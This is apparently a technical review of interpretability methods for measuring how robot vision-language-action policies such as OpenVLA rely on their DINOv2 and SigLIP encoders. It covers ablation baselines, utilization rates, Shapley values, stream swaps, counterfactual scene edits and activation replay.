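| One average vector for every patch | Differences between images and between patches | The stream's overall average |
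| A separate average for each patch position | Differences between images | Whatever usually appears at each place in the view |
| The average over the current image's own patches | Most information about where things are | A rough summary of what the image contains |
| Random noise | The content of the stream and the normal relations between features | At most, the usual average and spread |
| The constant that harms the policy least | Differences between images | Whichever fixed features suit the policy best |

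*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing activations with their dataset average removes only what varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. With a fixed camera, averaging each patch position gives something like a blurred picture of the table. If the mug stood in the same place in every recording, the average still contains its position, and the robot might pick it up even with DINOv2's output averaged out. The choice of dataset also matters, because an average over recordings of one task can still indicate which task it is, while an average over many tasks mostly can't.

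An average can also be an input that no real image would produce. Suppose a feature is +1 when the mug is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. Its average is 0, which corresponds to neither. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) still argues for averages over zeros, on the grounds that the average is the most general estimate of a value that the later layers can't access.

Replacing a stream with independent random noise removes the correlations between its features, so the result may look nothing like an encoder's output even if each number is in the normal range. The experimenter also has to decide whether to draw new noise at every step, which can make the robot's movements jittery, or keep the same noise for a whole rollout.

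The last option in the table comes from Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). For a robot policy, the experimenter would freeze all the weights and search for the constant r that minimizes the training loss on recorded data:

r* = arg min over r of E[ L(policy with the stream set to r) ].

Zeros and the dataset averages are also constants, so if the search succeeds and r can differ between patch positions, r* gives a loss at least as low as any of them on the data used for the search. If even r* greatly worsens the policy's performance, the policy needs information that changes from image to image.

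### Unfamiliar input or missing information

For patch i, let μᵢ be DINOv2's average features over a dataset and let δᵢ be the difference between the current image's features and that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses the same split for parts of language models. The first layer of the projector then computes

W_D μᵢ + W_D δᵢ + W_S sᵢ + b.

Replacing DINOv2's features with their average at each patch position removes W_D δᵢ, the only part of DINOv2's contribution that depends on the current image. Replacing them with zeros also removes W_D μᵢ, which is the same for every image and so is in effect part of the constant b in the trained policy. Zeroing the stream therefore removes the information from DINOv2 and also changes a constant that the later layers depend on.

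For example, in one of the layer's 8,704 units, with b = 0, DINOv2 might always contribute between −4.5 and −3.5, and SigLIP between −1 and +1. The total is then always −2.5 or lower, so the unit's output after the GELU is within 0.02 of zero. Replacing DINOv2's contribution with its average of −4 keeps the output near zero, but replacing it with zero lets the output rise as high as 0.84. The later layers rarely or never received such a signal from this unit in training, so the robot might fail even though DINOv2 supplied no useful information through the unit.

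*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing some of a network's internal values changed its behavior by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carried the information. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically outside the normal range for networks trained without randomly skipping layers. By the same reasoning, zeroing an encoder's output typically gives a policy values outside its normal range if it was trained without encoder dropout.

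However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacing features in image-classification networks with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with their averages. This may be because features in many such networks are exactly zero for most images, which would make zero the more typical value. Zero is much less likely to be typical for the vision transformers in OpenVLA, whose feature vectors have no particular reason to be near zero.

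Some evidence from robot policies indicates that the choice of replacement matters, although it concerns vision as a whole. In Zeng and She's controls, images with scrambled pixels gave 32% and 21% more action error than black images on the two SmolVLA suites, but 31% and 38% less on the two π0.5 suites. Zeng and She suggest that a policy can learn to ignore a black image because it never changes, while a scrambled image keeps supplying misleading features. They retrained the connection to the language model for each condition, so they did not test an unchanged policy, and they used only one seed. Still, their results show that testing only one replacement could give the wrong idea of how much damage the other would do.

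Several controls help to show whether a robot failed because it lacked information or because its later layers received unfamiliar input.

- Subtract the average and keep everything else, so that the projector receives δᵢ instead of μᵢ + δᵢ. All the differences between images are still there. If the robot fails anyway, the missing average is enough to break the policy, and a failure with zeros says little about information.
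- Try several reference values. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, reran its main experiments with averages because zero is an arbitrary value for a network's internal features. A robot that fails with zeros but succeeds with averages doesn't need whatever the averages removed.
- Shift the first layer's output in a random direction, by the same distance as the silencing did. If random shifts are just as harmful, the damage may have little to do with what DINOv2 encodes.
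- Compare the result with rollouts in which both streams are silent. A policy with SigLIP alone has more information than one with no vision, so if it does worse, missing information can't be the whole explanation.
- Watch the robot. A policy that doesn't know where the mug is might still reach smoothly toward a typical position, whereas a frozen or thrashing arm suggests a more general breakdown. This is weaker evidence than the other controls, since a policy could also respond to unfamiliar input with a smooth but wrong movement.

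Experimenters can also substitute features from another image. These are more likely to resemble what the projector received in training, but they may carry misleading information.

### Two measures of an encoder's contribution

The Conditional Utilization Rate expresses the damage from silencing one encoder as a fraction of the full score:

u(E) = (score with all encoders − score without E) / score with all encoders.

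A rate of 0.2 means the model loses a fifth of its score without E. A rate near zero means silencing E makes little difference while the other encoders are present, and a negative rate means silencing E raises the score.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced the measure in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022) for networks with two kinds of input. One of their networks recognized hand gestures from color video and depth data, with a branch for each. The color branch lost 63% of its accuracy when they replaced the depth information with its training-set average, while the depth branch lost only 1% without the color information. They hypothesize that such networks rely on whichever input they can learn from fastest and then fail to learn much from the other. A policy with two vision encoders might underuse one of them in the same way. *MILES* (2025) applies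 the same formula during training to track how much a network uses each type of input.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, adapted the rate to vision encoders, with zeros as the reference value. They also introduced the Information Gap, which is the highest rate among a model's encoders minus the lowest. With two encoders, the full score cancels out of the numerator:

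gap = |score without E₁ − score without E₂| / score with both.

The gap therefore measures the difference in how much the model relies on each encoder, but not how much it relies on either one. If silencing either encoder made a robot fail every time, the gap would be zero.

### What silencing does to vision-language models

Wang and colleagues tested eight vision-language models, three of which have two encoders. None of the models controls a robot. The benchmarks cover four categories: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and tasks that depend on visual detail. The scores in the table below are averages calculated from the four category results, and the gaps are the ones Wang and colleagues report.

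| Model | Both encoders | One silenced | The other silenced | Both silenced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-MoF 13B | 40.2 | 28.3 (CLIP) | 39.6 (DINOv2) | 29.9 | 40.6% |
| Eagle2 9B | 78.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 34.4 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 59.5 | 48.3 (SAM) | 47.6 (SigLIP) | 31.8 | 1.2% |

The table omits the names of Eagle2's encoders because Wang and colleagues list them as SigLIP and ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) in one place and as SigLIP and SAM (an encoder trained to outline objects) in another.

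I-MoF relies far more on CLIP than on DINOv2, but the figure of 40.6% exaggerates the difference. Wang and colleagues calculate the rates separately for each category and then average them. I-MoF can hardly read text in images, and its score in that category falls from 4.3 to 0.8 without CLIP, so a drop of only 3.5 points counts as an 82% loss. The gap is 28% when calculated from the average scores instead. A robot policy with a low success rate would have the same problem. Going from eight successes in 80 rollouts to four counts as a 50% loss, although a difference of four rollouts could easily be due to chance.

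The small gaps for the other two models have different explanations. DeepSeek-VL loses about a fifth of its score when either encoder is silenced, so both matter about equally. In Eagle2, the two encoders matter for different tasks. Silencing one lowers the score by 11% on general questions and 4% on text and charts, while silencing the other lowers it by less than 1% on general questions and 32% on text and charts. These differences mostly cancel out in the average. A robot policy could have a small overall gap for the same reason if it needed one encoder for grasping and the other for choosing the right object.

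The use of zeros may account for much of the largest losses in the study. Eagle-X4 8B Plus has four encoders, and zeroing EVA-02, a vision transformer, lowered its score on general questions from 66.5 to 11.0. With all four encoders zeroed, it scored 25.6. The model did much worse with three working encoders than with none, which is hard to explain by missing information alone.

Wang and colleagues also kept EVA-02 and silenced the other three encoders, once with zeros and once with averages:

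| Benchmark | All four encoders | Others set to zero | Others averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 71.4 | 62.3 | 69.8 |
| MMVP | 71.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| ScienceQA | 80.2 | 72.1 | 80.0 |
| TextVQA | 66.3 | 10.7 | 66.0 |

On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, the other three encoders seem essential when their features are replaced with zeros and almost useless when they are replaced with averages. Wang and colleagues interpret the result with averages as evidence that those encoders are redundant, and defend zeros as a more stringent test. But if the zeros themselves cause most of the damage, the more stringent test doesn't measure reliance more accurately. Wang and colleagues also describe the averages as the "element-wise mean" of the features without making clear whether they averaged over a dataset or within the current image. An average within the image could still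 carry some information about it.

Silencing only two of the four encoders gave almost the same scores with zeros as with averages. The choice of reference value may therefore matter little in one test but determine the result in another, even for the same model.

### When one encoder can cover for another

Cambrian-1 8B has four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt. Silencing SigLIP raised the model's score on tasks that depend on visual detail from 56.7 to 65.8, which is a Conditional Utilization Rate of −16%. Wang and colleagues think SigLIP probably introduces signals that conflict with those from the other encoders.

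However, SigLIP can also help. With the other three encoders silenced, ConvNeXt scored 55.9 on the same tasks, and restoring SigLIP raised the score to 63.2. Adding SigLIP as the fourth encoder instead lowered the score by nine points. Its contribution depends on which other encoders are active, so removing it from the full model measures only its effect alongside the other three.

The same problem can hide an encoder's importance in a policy with only two. Suppose a robot policy has the following success rates.

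| Streams present | Success |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 and SigLIP | 0.90 |
| SigLIP only | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

The Conditional Utilization Rate is 6% (0.05/0.90) for DINOv2 and 11% for SigLIP. Both rates are small, yet the policy almost always fails when it has neither encoder.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which one could add the encoders. DINOv2 adds 0.75 if it comes first (from 0.05 to 0.80) and 0.05 if it comes second (from 0.85 to 0.90). SigLIP adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second. The Shapley values are

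DINOv2: ½ (0.75 + 0.05) = 0.40

SigLIP: ½ (0.80 + 0.10) = 0.45.

The Shapley values add up to 0.85, the difference in score between having both encoders and having neither. With two encoders, the Shapley values always differ by the same amount as the single-encoder scores, here 0.05. They therefore rank the encoders in the same order as the Conditional Utilization Rate, but they also credit each encoder for performance that the other could have provided.

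Shapley values don't reveal whether the encoders are interchangeable. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with both encoders and 5% of the time with either one alone or neither has Shapley values of 0.425 each, close to those in the example, though its encoders can't replace each other at all. An additional calculation tells the two policies apart:

success with both − DINOv2 only − SigLIP only + neither.

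This is −0.70 for the policy in the table and +0.85 for the one that needs both. A negative number means the encoders overlap, and a positive one means they work better together than their separate contributions would suggest. Reporting all four success rates is simplest, since a reader can calculate any of these measures from them.

Eagle2 comes closest to the example among the two-encoder models that Wang and colleagues tested. Silencing one encoder lowers its score by 6 or 8 points and silencing both lowers it by 44, which gives Shapley values of about 21 and 23 points. In I-MoF, CLIP's Shapley value is 10.8 points and DINOv2's is −0.5, because the model scored slightly lower with DINOv2 alone than with no working encoder.

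All these scores depend on the reference value. If zeros make a policy fail when only one stream is present, the single-encoder scores will be too low and the encoders will look less interchangeable than they are. The precision of the scores depends on the number of rollouts. With 80 rollouts in each of the example's four conditions, the standard error of each Shapley value is about 0.04 and that of the difference between them is about 0.06, so the data wouldn't show which encoder contributes more.

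### Silencing compared with retraining

In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared silencing with retraining for Eagle-X5, a vision-language model with five encoders. Like OpenVLA, Eagle-X5 concatenates the encoders' features and passes them through a shared projector. They trained a separate model for each of the 31 possible encoder combinations, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and tested each on 16 benchmarks. For silencing, they used the results that Wang and colleagues had obtained with zeros.

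| Encoder removed | Points lost by silencing | Points lost by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Pix2Struct | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CLIP | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SAM | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The silencing column again shows averages of the category scores from Wang and colleagues. Pix2Struct is an encoder trained on screenshots of web pages.

The two methods give similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.82), but EVA-02 ranks first under silencing and ConvNeXt ranks first under retraining. The sizes of the performance drops differ more. Silencing EVA-02 lowers performance by almost eight points, yet a model trained without it does nearly as well as the full one. This is consistent with the full model having learned to depend on EVA-02 for information that the other encoders could also have supplied, though using zeros may account for some of the drop.

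Ding and colleagues treat retraining as the ground truth and silencing as an unreliable substitute. That is reasonable because they want to choose encoders for a new model. Silencing the three least important encoders leaves ConvNeXt and EVA-02, but the best retrained pair was ConvNeXt and CLIP, which scored 62.3 against 62.5 for all five encoders. For measuring an existing model's reliance on its encoders, it is better to address the problems with zeros by using better reference values.

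Ding and colleagues trained each combination once, and they note that small differences are only suggestive. The comparison's two columns come from different trained models, so the change at the top of the ranking could reflect differences between those models as well as between the methods. Scores can vary a good deal between training runs. For example, a version with EVA-02 alone scored 51.6 when Wang and colleagues trained it and 57.3 when Ding and colleagues did, on nearly the same benchmarks.

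Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger changes in the features lead to more changes in the answers. They zeroed one encoder's input, measured how far the features entering the projector moved for each question, and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They calculated the correlation between the two for 80 combinations of encoder, task type and experimental variant. The largest absolute correlation was 0.105 and the average was 0.030. Even at 0.105, the size of the feature change accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether answers changed.

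A robot policy might behave differently, because its actions can change by small amounts, while an answer is either the same or not. But the result is a good reason to check that the size of a change in features predicts changes in the robot's actions before using it to measure reliance.

### OpenVLA remains untested

No published study seems to have zeroed or averaged out either stream in a trained OpenVLA policy. *OpenVLA* compared separately trained policies.

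Results from vision-language models can't fill this gap. I-MoF barely uses DINOv2, but that doesn't show how much OpenVLA uses it. Unlike OpenVLA, I-MoF pairs DINOv2 with CLIP instead of SigLIP, gives each encoder its own projector, and is tested on benchmarks that don't require guiding a gripper to within a centimeter of a handle. Robot training has also changed both of OpenVLA's encoders. The three two-encoder models that Wang and colleagues tested showed three quite different patterns of reliance, so there is no general result to apply to OpenVLA.

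The test would need no training beyond a policy that already works in a simulator such as LIBERO. Three reference values would give ten conditions: the intact policy, plus DINOv2 silenced, SigLIP silenced and both silenced at each value. At 500 rollouts per condition, one suite of tasks would take 5,000 rollouts.

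## Swapping one stream and editing the image for one encoder only

Taking the replacement features from another real image avoids the problems with zeros and averages. In a stream swap, the policy runs on image A but receives one encoder's features from image B. For example, DINOv2 supplies features of a table with the mug on the left, while SigLIP supplies features of the same table with the mug on the right. Silencing tests how the robot manages without a stream, but a swap can also show which encoder the policy follows when the two disagree.

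Each stream is realistic by itself, but the pair may not be, because both encoders always received the same image during training. In the mug example, one patch can have a DINOv2 vector for the mug's handle and a SigLIP vector for bare table. The robot might fail because of this mismatch, even if it didn't need the information that the swap removed.

### Each encoder has its own copy of the image

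A swap is simple to run because the model code on Hugging Face gives each encoder its own half of the six-channel input. An experimenter can put image B in the first three channels, leave image A in the last three and run the model unmodified. This has the same effect as replacing DINOv2's feature vectors directly. OpenVLA-OFT has six channels for each camera, so with two cameras DINOv2 receives channels 1–3 and 7–9.

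The encoders are easy to mix up because their order varies between sources. The configuration file of an OpenVLA-style model on Hugging Face lists DINOv2 first, but comments in Hugging Face's *bridge_oft2 / modeling_prismatic.py*, an uploaded copy of OpenVLA-OFT's code, list SigLIP first. The output width shows which encoder is which, because DINOv2 produces 1,024 numbers per patch and SigLIP produces 1,152.

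The copies' different colour scales can also distort a swap. According to Hugging Face's *preprocessor config*, OpenVLA's preprocessing subtracts 0.485 from DINOv2's red channel and divides by 0.229, but uses 0.5 for both numbers with SigLIP. Copying SigLIP's version into DINOv2's channels would turn black into dark grey (0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1) and white into light grey (0.71), so the swap would also remove more than half of the picture's contrast.

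Other processing steps need the same care. The PyTorch version of OpenVLA's preprocessing includes JPEG compression and an optional crop to the central 90% of the image's area. If only one of the two images goes through these steps, the swap also introduces differences caused by compression or cropping.

### Choosing a donor

The donor is the image that supplies the replacement features, and the choice of donor determines what a swap can reveal.

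- Another moment in the same rollout has the same objects and background, but the arm is somewhere else. This donor can test whether a stream tells the policy how far the task has progressed, such as whether the gripper already holds the mug.
- Another scene changes almost everything. A large effect means that the policy relies on the stream, but not which information it uses.
- The same scene with one change gives the most specific result. If only the mug's position differs, a change in the gripper's path must come from that difference or from the contradiction it creates between the streams.

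In a rollout, the donor image also has to show the arm in its current position, and the arm in a recorded episode soon drifts from that position. In a simulator, the experimenter can copy the current state at every step, move the mug in the copy, render it from the same cameras and give those images to one encoder. This is hard with a real robot, so experimenters may have to photograph both versions of the scene with the arm in a fixed pose and test single predictions.

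One control uses a donor scene with no relevant change, such as one in which an object the robot doesn't need has moved as far as the mug did. This creates a similar contradiction between the streams without changing the correct action. If this swap disturbs the robot as much as the original one did, the experimenter can't attribute the original effect to the mug's position.

The other control swaps both streams, so both encoders receive image B. With the same instruction and robot state, the policy should then produce exactly the action it produces for B, and any difference indicates a bug. This control also shows whether the pair of images is useful. If the policy acts the same way on A and B, swapping one stream may reveal little about what the policy normally uses.

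Unlike swapping features, restoring an encoder's pretrained weights changes its output for every image. Gradient methods such as attribution patching can estimate the effects of many swaps without running each one.

### Making a single change to the scene

A counterfactual edit changes one thing about a scene to test whether the policy's action changes too. Most edits also alter something the experimenter didn't intend.

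| Edit | What it tests | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Move the target object | Whether the policy tracks its position | Its shadow, its apparent size and what it hides |
| Recolour the object | Whether colour helps the policy choose it | Reflections and contrast with the table |
| Remove the object | Whether the policy notices that it is missing | The correct action, which no longer exists |
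| Change its texture | Whether surface detail matters | How clearly its edges stand out |
| Change the background | Whether the surroundings affect the action | Overall brightness |

A simulator gives the most control, because the experimenter can change one property in the scene description and render the scene again with the arm, camera and lights fixed. Subtracting one rendering from the other should then show changes only at the object, its previous location and its shadow. An experimenter who edits photographs with an image generator should also use it to redraw the original object in its original place, as a control. If the redrawn image changes the robot's action, the policy is reacting to traces of the editing.

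Both encoders use attention, which lets information pass between patches, so even a perfectly local edit, such as moving a mug, can slightly change all 256 of an encoder's vectors. Replacing only the vectors at the mug's old and new positions would therefore transfer only part of the edit.

The edit also has to appear in every camera's image. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) blacked out the main camera but kept the wrist camera, and three policies still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. When both cameras were blacked out, success fell almost to zero. A policy might therefore use the wrist camera to find the mug's true position, even if the experimenter has moved the mug in both encoders' copies of the main view.

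### Showing the edit to neither encoder, one or both

The full test runs the policy in four conditions. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the edit moves the mug 6 cm to the right, and the experimenter adds up the sideways movement the policy commands in its next chunk of actions.

| Copies in which the mug has moved | Sideways movement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 cm |
| DINOv2's only | 3 cm |
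| SigLIP's only | 1 cm |
| Both | 6 cm |

Moving the mug for DINOv2 adds 3 cm if SigLIP still has the original image and 5 cm if SigLIP has the edited one. For SigLIP, the corresponding figures are 1 cm and 3 cm. Averaging them gives each encoder's share:

DINOv2: ½ [(3 − 0) + (6 − 1)] = 4 cm

SigLIP: ½ [(1 − 0) + (6 − 3)] = 2 cm.

These are Shapley values, with the unedited image in place of silent features. The interaction is

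6 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 cm.

The movements from the two single-encoder edits add up to only 4 cm, so the policy moves an extra 2 cm when both encoders receive the edited image. Each share includes half of this extra movement. The policy might respond fully only when both streams reflect the new position, or the conflict between streams might disrupt it. The control with an irrelevant object helps to distinguish these explanations.

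If the four averages have independent standard errors of σ, each share also has a standard error of σ, but the interaction has a standard error of 2σ. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the shares would therefore take four times as many rollouts. Using the same starting scenes in all four conditions can reduce the standard errors of both the shares and the interaction.

### What would support separate spatial and semantic roles

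To test whether DINOv2 supplies position and SigLIP supplies identity, an experimenter needs to edit position and identity separately. Suppose a red bowl is on the left, a blue bowl is on the right and the instruction is to pick up the red one. If the two encoders' roles are completely separate, the results should look like this:

| Edit | Shown to DINOv2 only | Shown to SigLIP only |
|---|---|---|
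| Both bowls move 2 cm to the right | Gripper shifts 2 cm | Gripper doesn't shift |
| The bowls exchange colours | Gripper still goes left | Gripper goes right |

Showing either edit to both encoders should have the same effect as showing it only to the encoder responsible, with little interaction between the two. If DINOv2 had the larger share of the response for both edits, that would just mean the policy relies on it more overall. The division could also be partial, with DINOv2's share clearly larger for position than for identity.

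The movement should be small because the grid of patches already contains some information about position. If the camera's view is a metre wide, each of the 16 columns covers about 6 cm, so the location in the grid of a SigLIP vector that identifies a red bowl also shows roughly where the bowl is. If DINOv2 contributes something special, it may be detail finer than a patch. A large move shown only to DINOv2 would also put the bowl's shape and identity in different patches, which could confuse the policy even if the two encoders have separate roles.

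Research on the encoders gives some reason to doubt a complete separation between them. *Sophon* (2026) reports that simple readouts from frozen DINOv2 and SigLIP models both identified spatial directions with about 85% accuracy. That information was concentrated in the middle layers, though, while OpenVLA uses the second-to-last layer. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found more abstract concepts in CLIP and more features specific to a visual style in DINOv2, so a change of texture might strongly affect DINOv2's stream.

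Recolouring an image should change SigLIP's stream if SigLIP behaves like its successor, SigLIP2. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), swapping an image's red and blue channels had nearly the same effect as a simple rotation of its SigLIP2 features. However, that edit recoloured the whole image, and none of these three studies tested how a robot policy uses the features.

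The identity edit works only if the policy uses the instruction. Fei and colleagues found that deleting the instruction barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's object suite and caused a significant drop only on the suite of long tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) instead reports that success on the goal suite fell from 98% to 12%. These results disagree, so an experimenter should delete the instruction from the chosen tasks before testing the encoders. If the robot still succeeds, swapping the bowls' colours may have no effect for reasons unrelated to either encoder.

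### Edits that both encoders see

No published study seems to have swapped a single encoder's stream in an OpenVLA-style policy. Zeng and She's grafting method replaces a whole encoder and trains a new connection for the replacement, so it doesn't show which stream an existing policy follows.

Fei and colleagues changed LIBERO scenes in seven ways and ran ten policies on them without retraining. Their image-editing results are the most relevant, but every edit changed the input to both encoders. The table shows success rates for three versions of OpenVLA.

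| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Background texture | 25.3% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Image noise or blur | 19.3% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Extra or moved objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

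All three policies use DINOv2 and SigLIP, but when the lighting changed, the original OpenVLA lost 72 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 11. The wrist camera explains some of the difference, since the version of OpenVLA-OFT without one lost 27 points. The rest must come from other differences between the policies, including their fine-tuned weights. We therefore can't infer an encoder's role from the kinds of edits that harm a policy.

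Fei and colleagues also split the object changes into two groups. Adding unfamiliar objects had little effect on π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target object greatly reduced success across the models. They conclude that the policies rely more on memorized positions than on an understanding of the objects. This is plausible, but success rates alone don't prove it, because a policy might detect that the target has moved and still fail to make the new movement accurately. Recording whether the gripper heads toward the new position would distinguish this failure from reliance on a memorized position.

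Their analysis of combined edits reveals a problem that also affects tests of two encoders. They applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and calculated a "compositionality gap". If s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with one change, s₁₁ is the rate with both and S is the sum of all four, their formula simplifies to

gap = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / S².

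The gap was consistently negative, so two changes together were worse than multiplying their separate effects would predict. The gap can have the opposite sign from the additive interaction used for the mug. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time with no edit, 60% with the edit in either encoder alone and 35% with it in both. The additive interaction is +5 percentage points, but the gap is negative because 0.35 × 0.90 is less than 0.60 × 0.60. Anyone claiming that two encoders reinforce each other should therefore specify whether the scale is additive or multiplicative.

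### Replaying one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues did something similar to a stream swap, but deeper inside the network. They recorded a policy's internal activations while it performed task A, then ran it on task B and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at each step. They tested five VLAs and ACT, a smaller policy that takes no instruction.

They made the replacements inside the language model or, in policies that have one, the separate module that generates actions. In OpenVLA-OFT they replaced activations in Llama 2, after the DINOv2 and SigLIP streams have merged, so their results provide no direct evidence about either encoder.

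To decide which task the robot was following, they compared the direction of its actions with those from ordinary rollouts of A and B:

Δ = cos(injected action, action for A) − cos(injected action, action for B).

The override rate is how often Δ favours A. Their main figures exclude near-ties, where Δ is within 0.05 of zero.

| Policy | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
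|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column uses the gripper's velocity instead of the action vector, so their values aren't directly comparable with those in the other rows. ACT's rate was 0%, but the injection left its actions unchanged, so this result can't serve as a control.

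SmolVLA's lower rate of 52.1% is hard to interpret because it averages 78.6% for injections into the action module and 25.6% for injections into the vision-language module, while the π0.5 figure comes from the action module alone. The method also replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to how SmolVLA interleaves the two modules, but these procedural differences could explain part of it.

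Their evidence that actions are tied to absolute positions comes partly from the robot's paths. In simulation, π0.5 moved toward the places where task A's objects had been, even though the current scene differed. They also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real UR10e arm and moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 cm. With the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them in the wrong order.

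The controls rule out some alternative explanations.

- Injecting random activations of the same size into π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 simulated episodes, close to chance.
- On the real arm, recorded activations made the robot follow task A in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activations did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23, and there were no such cases without injection.
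- Using a tenth of the fine-tuning data left the override rate at 54 out of 54.
- Shuffling the recorded steps reduced the rate only from 100% to 87%. This suggests that a high rate doesn't require the robot to reproduce the whole movement in order.

The recorded activations clearly matter, but Grant and colleagues injected them so late in the network that replay was almost inevitable. They overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action module, which left very little of the network to respond to the camera. When they also reused the random noise from which the policy generates actions, it reproduced the recorded action exactly.

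Partial replacement doesn't avoid this problem entirely. With a mixture of 25% recorded activations and 75% current ones, π0.5 followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes, and with equal parts it did so in 34 of 35. But the mixing happened at both layers, so the second layer received input that already contained recorded activations. If that layer passes most of its input through, the final mixtures are about 44% and 75% recorded, which makes the sharp increase less surprising.

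The results support the claim that the final activations specify a movement to a particular place instead of a general goal such as "pick up the mug". They don't show that the ordinary policy ignores where objects are, because without injection the policy on the real arm reached the displaced object. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions could be relative to the scene instead of absolute, and that they didn't test this by moving the entire simulated scene.

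For OpenVLA-OFT, they pooled results from injections at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and the last layer, and at all layers together. Separate results for the early layers would be more informative, because more of the network remains after the injection to respond to the current scene. Those results would still be about the merged streams. Applying the method to one encoder would amount to a stream swap, with the same kinds of random and no-injection controls.

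### When a policy has memorized where to go

An edit test can be misleading if the policy replays memorized movements. Suppose the mug always stood in the same place during training, and the policy learned to recognize the table and reach for that place. Recolouring the mug, adding other objects or changing the background in one encoder's copy of the image might not change how often the robot succeeds. The robot would seem to find the mug despite the edit, but it wouldn't be using either stream to locate it.

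Moving the mug in both copies would expose this policy, because the gripper would still go to the old position. LIBERO-PRO (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests this concern is realistic. According to Grant and colleagues, slightly moving the objects in that benchmark reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached at most 38%.

A policy with several memorized movements is harder to detect. If the mug stood in two places 6 cm apart during training, the policy may have learned a separate movement for each. Moving the mug from one place to the other could then shift the gripper by 6 cm. A swap might show that DINOv2's stream triggers this shift, even though the policy is using the stream to choose between two familiar scenes rather than to measure the mug's position.

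Testing positions between the familiar ones helps separate these possibilities. If the mug moves 2 cm in both copies, a policy that tracks it should shift the gripper by about 2 cm. A policy with two memorized movements is more likely to stay on its original course and then switch abruptly as the mug gets closer to the second position. The experimenter should run this test before dividing the response between encoders, because if the gripper doesn't follow the mug when both encoders receive the edited image, editing the image for only one of them can't reveal which stream the policy uses to locate the mug.

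Training on more varied scenes could make a policy more suitable for these tests. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes, and success with extra or moved objects rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. But this training may also have changed how much the policy relies on each encoder, so test results from the fine-tuned policy might not apply to the original.

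## Splitting gradient attribution by encoder

Researchers often plot a policy's attention weights over the image to see which regions affect its actions. If the policy joins its encoders' features patch by patch, these maps can't show which encoder it relies on. Each of the 256 visual tokens that reach OpenVLA's language model contains information from both DINOv2 and SigLIP, and an attention weight applies to the whole token. A large weight on the token for a mug's handle could reflect the DINOv2 features, the SigLIP features or both.

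A gradient measures how fast an output changes when each input number changes slightly. Just before the projector, the two encoders' features are joined but still occupy different positions, so an experimenter can compute the gradient for all of them at once and then add up each encoder's entries separately.

### The limits of attention maps

Wang and colleagues studied vision-language models with several encoders, comparing attention by activating one encoder at a time. This gives each encoder its own attention map, but the language model may distribute its attention differently when all the encoders are active.

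Attention maps can also miss a change in how a policy uses an image. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed how π0.5 combines the outputs of its late layers, without retraining the model. Masking the target object then shifted a late action representation by 8.7% instead of 5.6%, and a larger share of the gradient fell on the object in all five groups of tests. The attention maps barely changed. Attention weights determine how much a layer reads from each token, but not how later layers use that information.

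In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used π0.5, comparing attention with masking. They altered irrelevant parts of the images in three ways and measured how closely changes in each method's maps correlated with changes in the action. The correlations were 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.64 to 0.78 for masking, which blurred random regions of the image. The comparison is somewhat biased towards masking, because its maps are built from changes in the action. The attention weights came from the last block of SigLIP, before the language model had combined the image with the instruction. π0.5 has only one vision encoder, so neither study could compare encoders.

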